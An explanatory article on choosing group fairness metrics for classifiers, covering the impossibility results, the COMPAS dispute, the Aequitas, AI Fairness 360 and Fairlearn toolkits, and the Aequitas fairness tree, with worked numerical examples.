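# Choosing a group fairness metric: toolkits, decision guides and the limits of a fixed list

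## Group fairness metrics and why they conflict

Banks, insurers, courts and welfare offices use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, which claims to investigate and which defendants to keep in jail before trial. A group fairness metric is a statistic for checking how such a model treats different demographic groups. An analyst computes it for each group, such as men and women, and compares the results. One metric is the share of each group that the model flags, and another is the share of blameless people in each group that it flags. Researchers have proposed dozens of these metrics, and a model that looks fair on one will usually look unfair on another, for mathematical reasons that have little to do with how carefully it was built.

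Fairness toolkits and decision guides help people choose a metric. Toolkits, such as Aequitas, are software packages that compute many metrics at once and often offer ways to reduce gaps between groups. Decision guides are trees, flowcharts or sets of rules that lead from questions about an application to a recommended metric. Both work from a fixed list, a closed set of definitions from which the user chooses. Some counting shows why the definitions on such a list can't all hold at once.

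### Counting a model's errors

A binary classifier uses what a decision maker knows about a person to make one of two predictions, positive or negative. Many classifiers compute a score and predict positive for everyone above some threshold. The label is the recorded outcome that the classifier is meant to predict, such as whether an insurance claim turned out to be fraudulent. Analysts treat the label as the truth when they count errors, although it may be wrong or biased.

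The sensitive attribute is the characteristic that sorts people into groups, such as race, sex or age. Even if a model's inputs exclude it, many features that each correlate only slightly with sex or race can together reveal it with high accuracy (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan 2023, *Fairness and Machine Learning*, chapter *Classification*). An analyst who never collects the attribute can't compute any group metric.

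A "positive" prediction can be good or bad for the person concerned. In lending, it usually means that the applicant will repay, while in fraud detection it means that the person is suspected of fraud. This regularly confuses people because the same metric then measures a different harm. A false negative in lending is an applicant who would have repaid but is turned away, whereas in fraud detection it is a fraudster the model misses. In the example below, positive means that the model flags the person.

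A confusion matrix sorts people into four cells by comparing the model's predictions with the labels. In this example, groups A and B have 1,000 people each. The base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome, is 40% in A and 20% in B. In both groups, the model flags 60% of the people who have the outcome and 10% of those who don't.

| Cell | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP): flagged, has the outcome | 240 | 120 |
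| False negatives (FN): not flagged, has the outcome | 160 | 80 |
| False positives (FP): flagged, does not have the outcome | 60 | 80 |
| True negatives (TN): not flagged, does not have the outcome | 540 | 720 |

### Three families of metrics

Almost every group fairness metric divides one or two of these cells by some total, and the choice of total is the metric's most important feature. *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making* (Hertweck and Heitz, 2021) describes this as a choice of which people to compare: everybody, only people with the same label, or only people who received the same decision. These comparisons correspond to the families that Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call independence, separation and sufficiency.

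Independence requires that the prediction be unrelated to group membership. For a yes-or-no prediction, this is called demographic parity or statistical parity, and it means that the same share of each group is flagged. That share is (TP + FP) / n, where n is the size of the group. Demographic parity doesn't use the label, which is an advantage when nobody trusts the label but also leaves a loophole. *Classification* gives the example of a company that satisfies demographic parity by hiring from two groups at the same rate, but chooses carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The careless hires do worse, which gives their group a bad track record.

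Separation requires that the prediction be independent of group membership given the label. Equalized odds requires both equal true positive rates, TP / (TP + FN), and equal false positive rates, FP / (FP + TN). Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates, and predictive equality requires only equal false positive rates. Supporters of these metrics argue that mistakes harm people and no group should bear more than its share of them. Critics reply that when base rates differ, even the best possible predictor generally has unequal error rates, so equalizing them means serving some group worse than one could. Separation also assumes that the label measures what people deserve, so it does little good if the label reflects past injustice.

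Sufficiency reverses the condition by requiring the label to be unrelated to group membership once the prediction is known. A flag should mean the same thing whoever gets it. Predictive parity requires equal precision (also called positive predictive value, or PPV), TP / (TP + FP), across groups. This is equivalent to requiring equal false discovery rates, FP / (TP + FP), since the two add up to one. Predictive parity is a relaxed form of sufficiency, as the definitions collected in *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2021) show. Full sufficiency also requires negative predictions to be right equally often in each group, that is, equal TN / (TN + FN). For scores, the corresponding requirement is calibration, which means that in every group, 70% of people with a score of 0.7 should have the outcome. Ordinary machine learning tends to produce approximate calibration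 without an explicit constraint, provided the model can detect group membership, so requiring sufficiency may change very little in practice.

Some toolkits report the false positive share, FP / n, which fits none of the families. It is the share of everyone in the group who is wrongly flagged. It equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group without the outcome, so it depends on both the model's behavior and the group's base rate.

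The table applies all of these to the example. The last column gives the disparity ratio, which is a group's value divided by the reference group's value. Here the reference group is group A.

| Metric | Quantity compared | Family | Group A | Group B | Ratio, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share flagged | Independence | 30% | 20% | 0.67 |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate | Separation | 60% | 60% | 1.00 |
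| Predictive equality | False positive rate | Separation | 10% | 10% | 1.00 |
| Predictive parity | Precision | Sufficiency | 80% | 60% | 0.75 |
| Predictive parity | False discovery rate | Sufficiency | 20% | 40% | 2.00 |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged, of everyone | None | 6% | 8% | 1.33 |

The model satisfies equalized odds exactly, since both error rates match across the groups. It burdens group A when judged by demographic parity, because it flags that group 1.5 times as often as group B, but it burdens group B when judged by the false discovery rate, because flags in that group are wrong twice as often. Precision is one minus the false discovery rate, yet the ratio of group B to group A is 0.75 for precision and 2.00 for the false discovery rate, so reporting errors instead of successes changes how alarming the gap looks.

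### Why unequal base rates force a choice

None of this comes from a flaw in the example. Write p for a group's base rate, n for its size, and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. The group then contains p × n people with the outcome, so TP = TPR × p × n, and likewise FP = FPR × (1 − p) × n. Precision is TP / (TP + FP), from which it follows that (1 − PPV) / PPV = FP / TP. Substituting the two expressions and solving for the false positive rate gives

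FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

That is 0.667 × 0.25 × 0.6 in group A and 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.6 in group B, which both come to 10%.

This identity is central to *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), which writes the TPR in the formula above as 1 − FNR, where FNR is the false negative rate. The modeler doesn't control a group's base rate. If base rates differ between groups while precision is equal, the true positive rate, the false positive rate or both must also differ.

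Suppose group B's precision in the example is raised to group A's 80% to achieve predictive parity. If the model still identifies 60% of the people with the outcome, it can make only 30 false positives in group B, down from 80. Group B's false positive rate then falls to 3.75% while group A's stays at 10%, which violates predictive equality. Keeping group B's rate at 10% would make 80% precision impossible, because 80 false positives would require 320 true positives and only 200 people in the group have the outcome.

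The other pairs of families conflict too. If both error rates match across groups, the gap in the share flagged equals the gap in base rates times the difference between TPR and FPR. In the example, this is 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10, the 10-point gap in the table. The gap disappears only if base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR, in which case the model does no better than random selection. Independence and sufficiency conflict because each group's base rate is a weighted average of the share of flagged people who have the outcome and the share of unflagged people who have it, with weights set by the share of people flagged. Sufficiency makes the two outcome shares match across groups and independence makes the weights match, so satisfying both requires equal base rates. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove more generally that when base rates are unequal, no useful score short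 of a perfect one satisfies any two of the three families.

These results concern whole families of metrics, and the relaxed metrics are easier to satisfy together. In the earlier example, equal opportunity and predictive parity both held, but false positive rates were unequal. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical high school that offers tutoring to students at risk of failing ninth grade. Its administrators might want to select privileged and underprivileged students at equal rates and also miss equal shares of those who need help, which requires both demographic parity and equal false negative rates. Both can hold, but only by giving up something else. In the running example, flagging 30% of group B while still catching 60% of the people with the outcome would mean 180 false positives, a false positive rate of 22.5%.

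The arithmetic rules out some combinations of metrics but doesn't rank the rest. Hertweck and Heitz conclude that the choice among metrics needs a moral justification and that a technical one is not enough.

### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became public in 2016 through COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organization ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. Among those with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those arrested again, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded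 that the score was biased against Black people.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, pointed to different numbers from the same data. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were later arrested again, so the score meant roughly the same thing for both groups. The company's *Response to ProPublica*, published under its later name, equivant, rejects the finding of racial bias outright. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, an outside rejoinder on the US courts' website, attributes ProPublica's conclusion to faulty statistics.

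Both sides described the data correctly. ProPublica tested separation, and Northpointe tested sufficiency. The base rates in these data are 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Because the base rates differ and precision is similar, the identity guarantees some imbalance in the error rates, but it does not determine the size of that imbalance.

Dividing the identity for one group by the identity for the other splits the 1.9-fold gap in false positive rates into three factors: 1.63 from the base rates, 1.38 from the higher true positive rate among Black defendants, and 0.85 from their slightly higher precision. The difference in true positive rates is also partly a base-rate effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a constructed example of a score that is calibrated for two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. At every common threshold, the group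 with the higher base rate has a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate.

Equalizing error rates can make other metrics worse. In that constructed case, separate thresholds for the two groups equalize the error rates but lower precision in the group with the lower base rate from 68.5% to 53.9%, and overall accuracy from 75.1% to 72.9%. Chouldechova tried something similar on the Broward County data, reinterpreting the scores so that they were wrong equally often for Black and white defendants. According to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, the flags were then right 69% of the time for Black defendants and still 59% of the time for white defendants, which widened the gap in precision from 4 points to 10.

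The same article reports that four groups of scholars, working separately, had found the two kinds of fairness incompatible. One group was Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), who wrote *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Their theorem is about scores, so it doesn't depend on where the threshold is set. The paper's fairness conditions are calibration within each group and two kinds of balance: people who have the outcome should get the same average score in both groups, and so should people who don't.

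When two groups have different base rates, a score usually can't be calibrated in both and also give people with the same outcome the same average score in both. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. If people with the outcome average x and people without it average y, in both groups, then p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, which rearranges to p × (1 − x) = (1 − p) × y. Two different values of p can both satisfy this only when x = 1 and y = 0, which means perfect prediction.

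The finding was partly a rediscovery. Researchers studying educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s had proposed similar criteria. In 1971 the psychologist Richard Darlington set out four and argued that they were incompatible except in degenerate cases.

### The exceptions, exact and approximate

Kleinberg and colleagues' three conditions can all hold only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. The identity for yes-or-no predictions allows slightly more. If the model makes no false positives in either group, precision is 100% in both, and equalized odds and predictive parity can hold together even if the model misses many people. A useless model that correctly flags nobody can also satisfy both, with zero precision in each group. When base rates differ, neither case satisfies full sufficiency unless the model is perfect, because negative predictions will be right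 more often in one group than in the other.

Equal base rates make parity possible but don't guarantee it. In an invented insurance example by Ruf and Detyniecki, men's and women's claims have the same fraud rate, one third, yet the model clears 79% of men's legitimate claims and only 57% of women's.

An analyst also cannot safely create equal base rates by resampling the data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study of hiring data in which resampling seemed to produce parity on the usual metrics, but a check against audit-study data still showed a disparity of about 10%. People who start from "we're all equal" will also disagree with those who start from "what you see is what you get" about whether a recorded gap in base rates is real.

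Bell and colleagues object that the theorems concern exact equality, which people who audit models rarely demand. A difference of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points may satisfy them. When differences that small are allowed, Bell and colleagues find many combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and precision that are close to equal across groups, even with moderately different base rates. This shows that such combinations are mathematically possible, but not that a model can be trained to achieve them. In experiments with actual models on five real datasets, they also find that a tight limit on how many people the model may select can make near-equality easier to reach.

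This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that nearly satisfying all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, but they didn't explore how much a realistic tolerance would allow. Smola and Smola give a lower bound for demographic parity and equalized odds. The gap in the share flagged plus the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) must be at least the gap in base rates times the difference between TPR and FPR in either group. The running example is exactly at that limit, 10 percentage points, so no other model that separates people equally well could have a smaller total.

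Whether a gap between groups falls within a tolerance can depend on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. Suppose a better model still identifies 60% of the people with the outcome in both groups, but makes only 43 false positives in group A and 30 in group B. Precision is then 85% in A and 80% in B, and the false positive rates are 7.2% and 3.8%. Every gap is under 5 percentage points, which many auditors would accept. But group A's false positive rate is 1.9 times group B's, the same ratio that ProPublica found between Black and white defendants.

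## What fairness toolkits compute

Fairness toolkits automate this arithmetic, and some also compare the results with a standard. Aequitas goes furthest, labelling a model fair or unfair in its report. The University of Chicago's Center for Data Science and Public Policy released the open-source toolkit in May 2018 for data scientists comparing models during development and policymakers deciding whether to accept one. In *Aequitas*, Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) tell policymakers to repeat the audit periodically, because a model in use can become less fair over time.

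### One audit in Aequitas

The audit starts from a table with one row per person. The Aequitas documentation lists the columns as a score, a label and at least one attribute, such as race or sex. The score can be a yes-or-no prediction or a number to which the user applies a threshold. Without labels, the software can still compare how often the model flags people in each group, but it can't count errors. In the running example, the table would have 2,000 rows and an attribute column with the values A and B.

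The user then picks a reference group, which in Aequitas can be the largest group (the default), the group with the lowest value on each metric, or a group the user names. The software computes every metric and its disparity ratio for each group. A ratio passes if it lies between a threshold and the threshold's reciprocal. The default threshold is 0.8, so ratios from 0.8 to 1.25 pass.

The metric names in the Aequitas report can be misleading. *Source code for src.aequitas.fairness* (Ghani, Saleiro and Hinkson, 2018) uses "Impact Parity" for what most people call demographic or statistical parity. Its "Statistical Parity" compares each group's share of all the people flagged, which depends on the group's size.

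The table shows the audit results for the example, with group A as the reference. The last column adds a test that Aequitas doesn't apply, a limit of 10 percentage points on the gap. *Fair Enough* (Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) reports that IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit treats differences within this limit as fair.

| Measure in Aequitas | Quantity compared | Group A | Group B | Ratio, B to A | Gap in points |
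|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact Parity | Share flagged | 30% | 20% | 0.67, fail | 10.0, pass (just) |
| Statistical Parity | Share of all flagged people | 60% | 40% | 0.67, fail | 20.0, fail |
| FDR Parity | False discovery rate | 20% | 40% | 2.00, fail | 20.0, fail |
| FOR Parity | False omission rate, FN / (FN + TN) | 22.9% | 10% | 0.44, fail | 12.9, fail |
| FPR Parity | False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 1.00, pass | 0, pass |
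| FNR Parity | False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 1.00, pass | 0, pass |
| NPV Parity | Negative predictive value, TN / (FN + TN) | 77.1% | 90% | 1.17, pass | 12.9, fail |

The first six measures are those in the documentation's standard run. According to Aequitas' *Understanding Output*, the report labels a model fair only if it passes every metric. This model fails four of the six, so the report labels it "unfair", even though it satisfies equalized odds exactly.

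Hardly any model could pass all six measures. The ratio for Statistical Parity equals the ratio for Impact Parity multiplied by the ratio of the two groups' sizes, so both can lie between 0.8 and 1.25 only if the larger group is at most 1.56 times the size of the smaller one. The COMPAS file in the Aequitas documentation has 3,696 Black defendants and 18 Native American ones, so every model fails at least one of the two. Unequal base rates also make it difficult to pass all four error measures at once. The individual rows of the report are therefore much more informative than its overall verdict.

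### How the verdict moves

The model fails on the false omission rate but passes on negative predictive value, although the two add up to one. As with precision and the false discovery rate, the ratio depends on whether the auditor reports errors or successes, and here that determines whether the model passes. The difference is 12.9 points either way, so using differences avoids this problem, but they can hide a large relative gap between two small rates.

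Swapping the reference group in a two-group audit turns a ratio of 0.67 into 1.5. The verdict stays the same because the band is symmetric, but the other group now appears in the report as the one without parity, since the reference group always has a ratio of 1. In the COMPAS data, Black defendants are the default reference because they are the largest group. With that default, the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica found appears as a failure for white defendants, whose ratio is about 0.5. An older Aequitas example on PyPI, the main index of Python packages, uses white defendants as the reference instead.

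With three groups, the choice of reference group can also change whether a group passes. Suppose we add a group C of 2,000 people to the example, and the model flags 24.5% of them. C is the largest group, so it becomes the default reference. The ratios for the share flagged are then 1.22 for A and 0.82 for B, and every group passes Impact Parity. With A as the reference, B still fails at 0.67.

One of the audits that Saleiro and colleagues ran on real models shows that the same gap can fail a test based on ratios and pass one based on differences. A large American city wanted to offer preventive help to the 150 people most likely to reoffend, out of about 400,000. Because the help was meant to benefit people, the auditors worried most about those the model missed, so they judged it by the false omission rate. This was 5.6% for African Americans and 3.5% for white people, a ratio of 1.6, which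 is a clear failure. Measured as a difference, the gap is 2.1 percentage points, well inside a 10-point limit.

The failure also probably isn't evidence about the model, which selected only 0.055% of African Americans and 0.028% of white people. When a model selects so few people, each group's false omission rate is almost equal to its base rate. Choosing those African Americans perfectly would have lowered their rate by less than 0.06 percentage points, and giving all 150 places to African Americans would have lowered it by less than 0.2. Saleiro and colleagues add that the city's existing method was more biased on this metric, but it also selected 150 people, so the difference must have been tiny.

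### Where the 0.8 came from

The 0.8 threshold comes from the "four-fifths rule" or "80% rule". *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation for Fairlearn, another open-source toolkit, traces the rule to US federal employment law. Under that law, a selection rate below four-fifths of the comparison group's is one of many statistics that can serve as prima facie evidence of discrimination, meaning enough to support an initial case. The person suing must still show a causal link, and the court looks at the particulars of the case.

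The test therefore can't prove that an employer broke the law or complied with it. Fairlearn's maintainers write that the rule has "no validity" outside its original setting, and they worry that a passing ratio gives people an unjustified sense of legal safety. That seems right. The toolkits also extend the rule by applying its threshold for selection rates to error rates.

Even comparing selection rates requires deciding which outcome counts as being selected. If a flag in the running example means an investigation, the favorable outcome is not being flagged. The model leaves 70% of group A and 80% of group B unflagged, so the ratio for A is 0.875, which passes. Aequitas compares the shares flagged, 30% and 20%, and reports a failure for the same decisions.

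### AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn

IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), released in 2018, has the longest list of metrics of the three toolkits, though published counts differ. Tejada (2020), in *The AI Fairness 360 toolkit is becoming even more accessible*, reported over 70 metrics and 11 algorithms for reducing bias, while Majumder and colleagues counted 45 metrics a year later. Many are variants of one another, such as the difference and the ratio of the same error rate. Others go beyond comparing groups, including measures of individual fairness, which assess whether similar people get similar results, and measures that apply to a dataset before anyone trains a model.

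The group metrics in AIF360 compare an "unprivileged" group with a "privileged" one, so the user must first specify which is which. Majumder and colleagues give AIF360's fair range for ratios as 0.8 to 1.2. Unlike the band in Aequitas, this range isn't symmetric, so the result can depend on which group is labelled privileged. Group C's share flagged is 0.82 times group A's, which passes, but swapping the groups gives a ratio of 1.22, which fails.

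Fairlearn has fewer metrics, 16 by the same count, and needs no reference group. Its ready-made functions compare the group with the highest value to the group with the lowest. For equalized odds, Fairlearn reports the larger of two gaps, one in true positive rates and the other in false positive rates. In the two-group example, its demographic parity ratio is 0.67 and its equalized odds difference is zero. Neither metric would show the 20-point gap in precision. Majumder and colleagues' table of metrics lists gaps in false discovery and false omission rates as built into AIF360 but not Fairlearn.

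Oracle's *Fairness Metrics* describes a default that compares each group with everyone else and averages the differences. For the share flagged in the three groups above, this gives about 4.6 points, while Fairlearn's difference between the highest and lowest groups is 10 points.

The toolkits also differ in the help they offer with choosing. When IBM launched AIF360, IBM Research's *Introducing AI Fairness 360* conceded that users might find it confusing to work out which metrics suited their case, and pointed them to separate guidance material. Fairlearn's documentation attaches a reason and a warning to each metric:

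- Demographic parity may suit data with known biases, but it ignores the labels.
- Equalized odds may suit cases where the labels are sound and both kinds of error matter about equally.
- Equal opportunity may suit cases where extra false positives do much less harm than missed true positives.

Examples also steer users, since many start by copying one. The Aequitas quickstart plots true positive rates, false positive rates and the share flagged, under an instruction to select the metric of interest. Its example of correcting a model equalizes false positive rates but gives no reason to choose that metric. Fairlearn's worked examples use demographic parity and equalized odds. Its introductory tutorial previously predicted income from US census records in the Adult dataset, but switched to hospital data on diabetes patients, according to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of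 fairlearn*. AIF360's tutorials include ones on credit scoring and medical expenditure, according to its Linux Foundation page.

| | Aequitas | AI Fairness 360 | Fairlearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it compares | Each group with a reference group | An unprivileged group with a privileged one | The highest group value with the lowest |
| Form of the result | Ratios | Differences and ratios | Differences and ratios |
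| Range treated as fair | 0.8 to 1.25 | −0.1 to 0.1 for differences, 0.8 to 1.2 for ratios | None; the documentation warns against a general 0.8 rule |
| Newest release | 1.0.0, January 2024 | 0.6.1, April 2024 | 0.14.0, June 2026 |

Only Fairlearn is clearly under active development. Its package listing on piwheels, *fairlearn*, shows releases in October 2025 and June 2026. The piwheels listing for AIF360, *aif360*, dates its newest version to April 2024. By June 2026, AIF360's code had not changed in more than a year and the project had 210 open issues, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms.

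The latest version of Aequitas, as listed on PyPI's *Aequitas* in May 2026, is Aequitas Flow, which Snyk's *aequitas* dates to January 30, 2024. It keeps the original audit and adds a way to train and compare fairer models. In *Aequitas Flow*, Jesus, Saleiro and colleagues (2024) describe 15 methods that alter the training data, the training itself or the finished scores. The software tries many settings for each method and plots the resulting models by performance and fairness. It highlights the model with the best trade-off, which depends on the fairness metric the user chose for the plot. Aequitas Flow handles only yes-or-no predictions, whereas AIF360 and Fairlearn also support models that predict a number. Jesus and colleagues say that neither of those toolkits has a built-in process for running such experiments from start to finish.

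### Thirty metrics in ten clusters

Majumder and colleagues tested whether 30 metrics from AIF360, 26 for models' predictions and four for datasets, mostly measure the same thing. For each of seven public datasets, including COMPAS and Adult, they trained an ordinary logistic regression and two models that try to reduce bias. They repeated this on 25 different splits of the data and recorded which metrics rose and fell together. They then grouped the metrics by these correlations into seven clusters for the prediction metrics and three for the dataset metrics. They advise users to decide what type of fairness matters, find its cluster and test one metric from it.

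The clusters partly match the families of metrics described earlier. False discovery rates form one cluster, and false omission rates form another with overall error rates, so the sufficiency metrics are in different clusters from the separation metrics. But demographic parity is in the same cluster as true and false positive rates. Correlation can group them this way because two metrics can rise and fall together across splits of the data while only one is at an acceptable level. In the running example, one metric from that cluster has a ratio of 0.67 and two others have a ratio of exactly 1, so the verdict from testing only one of them would depend on which one was chosen.

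The metrics also gave conflicting results on whether a model was fair. For the ordinary logistic regression, the share of prediction metrics that indicated unfairness ranged from 23% on a dataset of student grades to 77% on a dataset of Titanic passengers. On the student data, the result often depended on whether the metric was a difference or a ratio. AIF360 has both forms for six of the quantities, and four of those six passed as a difference but failed as a ratio.

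Some of the disagreement comes from the thresholds. One of the 26 metrics is the overall share of people who get the favorable prediction, which doesn't compare groups. Majumder and colleagues gave it an ideal value of zero, so it was labeled "unfair" on all seven datasets. Several other metrics almost always passed because their values are typically around 0.002 and the cutoff was 0.1. Majumder and colleagues acknowledge that different thresholds, models or datasets could change their results.

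The metrics still disagreed after the researchers reweighted the Adult training data to make groups more equal, with 13 moving toward their ideal values and 13 moving away. The study provides good support for the claim that reporting all 30 metrics is wasteful, but much weaker support for the claim that any metric in a cluster can replace the others.

### When a gap is noise

The ratios so far don't account for sampling error, which can be large for a small group. Suppose a model flags half of a large reference group and, in the long run, would flag half of a smaller group too. If the smaller group's sample had 18 people (the number of Native American defendants in the COMPAS file), the ratio of the two flag rates would still fall outside the 0.8 to 1.25 band 36% of the time.

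Error rates are even less certain, because they use only part of each group. Suppose the running example had 100 people in each group instead of 1,000, with every proportion unchanged. Precision would still be 80% in A and 60% in B, but those figures would come from only 30 flagged people in A and 20 in B. The standard error of a proportion q among m people is √(q(1 − q) / m), which gives 7.3 points for A and 11.0 for B. A 95% confidence interval for the 20-point gap would then run from about −6 to 46 points, so the true gap could be zero. With 1,000 people in each group, the interval runs from about 12 to 28 points.

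A toy dataset in Fairlearn's documentation has 18 people in three groups, and its equalized odds difference is 1.0, the worst possible value. That value is the difference between the false positive rates of two groups, one with two people who lack the outcome and the other with only one such person.

Aequitas can test whether gaps are statistically significant, and its COMPAS example checks whether small groups explain an unfair result. Fairlearn can estimate uncertainty by bootstrapping, or recomputing a metric on many random resamples of the data. But Aequitas's pass or fail result depends only on the ratio. Auditing many groups also makes false positives more likely. The COMPAS example has 11 groups across race, sex and age. Three are reference groups, and comparing the other eight on six measures takes 48 comparisons. If no real gaps existed, tests at the usual 5% level would still flag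 two or three as significant on average.

Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, propose a rule for deciding when a gap justifies doing something, a property they call statistical actionability. Their rule considers four things:

- the size of the gap
- the probability that the true gap exceeds a level worth acting on
- the width of the confidence interval
- the number of people with the outcome in the smaller group

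The rule recommends reducing the gap, collecting more data, monitoring, or doing nothing for now. In simulations where the true gaps were known, acting on the measured gap alone raised a false alarm in 37% of the cases that needed no action and missed 16% of the real problems. The rule cut these figures to 4% and 5%. Relying on confidence intervals alone missed 45% of the real problems.

Fan and Wang also applied the rule to 38 audits of standard datasets. Based on the measured gap alone, 32 of them warranted action. Under the rule, only eight of those 32 still did, while 20 needed more data and four needed monitoring. The true gaps in these datasets are unknown, so the audits show how often the evidence is thin but can't test whether the rule is right. The rule became too cautious when real bias was very rare. Requiring strong evidence also makes the smallest groups wait longest for a remedy,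 and Fan and Wang accept that rare but serious harms may justify acting sooner.

### What the user still has to decide

When Saleiro and colleagues tried Aequitas on real projects before its release, both data scientists and policymakers complained that they couldn't connect so many metrics to their actual problem. The team responded by drawing a decision tree. Oracle's developers write that choosing a metric "cannot be fully automated", and it is only one of several choices that the software can't make on good grounds, although a default will often make them silently:

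- which prediction counts as positive, and whether it helps or harms the person who receives it
- whether the label is accurate enough to count errors against
- which attributes to check, how finely to divide them, and whether to combine them, as with race and sex
- which metric or metrics matter
- which groups to compare with which
- whether to use ratios or differences, and how large a gap to tolerate
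- how much evidence to require before acting on a gap
- whether to respond by changing the model, changing the threshold, gathering more data or not using the model at all

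## The Aequitas fairness tree

Saleiro's team called its decision tree the fairness tree. It connects two of the decisions above: what a positive prediction does to the person who receives it, and which metric to use. The tree appears in the web version of Aequitas, but it works with any toolkit that reports the same metrics, as the catalogue entry *Fairness Decision Tree* points out. Readers of Amsterdam's *Fairness Handbook* also choose a metric with a fairness tree.

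### The questions and where they lead

A user starts by deciding whether they are concerned about representation or errors. The Aequitas documentation describes the representation concern as interventions that don't reach a representative part of the population, and the error concern as a system being wrong about certain groups.

Users who choose representation then decide between equal numbers and proportional numbers. Suppose a group of 3,000 people and a group of 1,000 share 40 places. Equal numbers would give each group 20 places, while proportional numbers would give the larger group 30 and the smaller group 10.

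Users who choose to focus on errors decide whether the intervention is punitive, meaning it burdens the people selected, or assistive, meaning it helps them. If it is assistive, they also decide whether the program can reach most of the people who need it or only a small fraction. If it can reach only a small fraction, the questions end there. Otherwise, users make a final decision about which people errors should be equal among. The table shows every endpoint of the tree, with the ratios for the two-group example.

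| Concern | Last answer | Metric to equalize | Ratio, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Equal numbers from each group | Share of all flagged people | 0.67 |
| Representation | Numbers in proportion to group size | Share flagged (demographic parity) | 0.67 |
| Errors, punitive | Everyone in the group | False positive share, FP / n | 1.33 |
| Errors, punitive | People who are flagged | False discovery rate | 2.00 |
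| Errors, punitive | People who should not be flagged | False positive rate | 1.00 |
| Errors, assistive, reaches few | (no further question) | Recall, another name for the true positive rate | 1.00 |
| Errors, assistive, reaches most | Everyone in the group | Missed people as a share of the group, FN / n | 0.50 |
| Errors, assistive, reaches most | People who get no help | False omission rate | 0.44 |
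| Errors, assistive, reaches most | People who need help | False negative rate | 1.00 |

No early version of the tree had all nine endings. The web version by Saleiro and colleagues offers only the six metrics of the standard audit described earlier. In *Case Study*, Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues (2020) published a tree that covers only errors. It added the two metrics that are shares of the whole group, and recall for small assistive programs.

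### Why help and punishment lead to different errors

The punitive branch contains only metrics built on false positives, and the assistive branch only metrics built on false negatives, because errors harm different people in the two kinds of program. When the intervention is a fine or a night in jail, errors harm the people selected by mistake (false positives), whereas with housing assistance they harm the people who needed it and didn't get it (false negatives).

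Saleiro and colleagues originally put very expensive interventions on the tree's false positive branch too, even harmless ones. In later work on a program in Los Angeles, Rodolfa and colleagues instead see wasted staff effort as raising few questions of equity. The later position makes more sense, because a program's expense is a good reason to keep false positives low overall but not to equalize them between groups.

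Many programs aren't clearly punitive or assistive. *Context matters*, a guide to using predictive analytics in services, warns that extra services can burden or stigmatize the people selected for them. Oracle classifies a model that picks job applicants for interviews as assistive, since being picked is good for the applicant. If the same model picked applicants to reject instead, it would be punitive, and the people who had been false negatives would be false positives.

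The answer can also change after the audit. The Los Angeles program offers social services to people who keep returning to court, and Rodolfa and colleagues say the assumption that this helps them needs regular testing. They also acknowledge that the wrong agency could misuse the system. A list of people likely to be arrested again is assistive when a caseworker uses it, but a police department could use the same list for extra surveillance, and false positives would then matter most.

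### An inspection program

Saleiro and colleagues give housing inspections as their example of a punitive intervention, because a landlord with violations faces fines and repair costs. If groups A and B in the running example are landlords, the outcome is a violation and a flag leads to an inspection, then the intervention is punitive. The city cares about errors, so only the last question remains, and there is a reasonable case for each of its answers.

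If the city is most concerned about landlords who have done nothing wrong, the metric is the false positive rate. Under this metric, a law-abiding landlord's chance of being inspected shouldn't depend on group. That chance is 10% in both groups, so the ratio is 1.00 and the program passes.

If the city is instead most concerned about the landlords it inspects, and its other answers stay the same, the metric becomes the false discovery rate, which is 20% in group A and 40% in group B. Inspectors find nothing twice as often in group B, which suggests that the city is acting on weaker evidence there. The ratio of 2.00 fails the Aequitas test.

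A city worried about the burden on each community as a whole would divide the number of needless inspections in each group by the size of the whole group. This gives 6% and 8%, a ratio of 1.33, which also fails. The model treats innocent landlords in the two groups alike, but they make up a larger share of group B, so a larger share of its members get a needless inspection.

The tree also leaves out whether a city has the data to calculate each rate. A city can calculate the false discovery rate from its inspection records. The false positive rate requires knowing which uninspected landlords have no violations, and a city usually learns that only by inspecting some of them at random.

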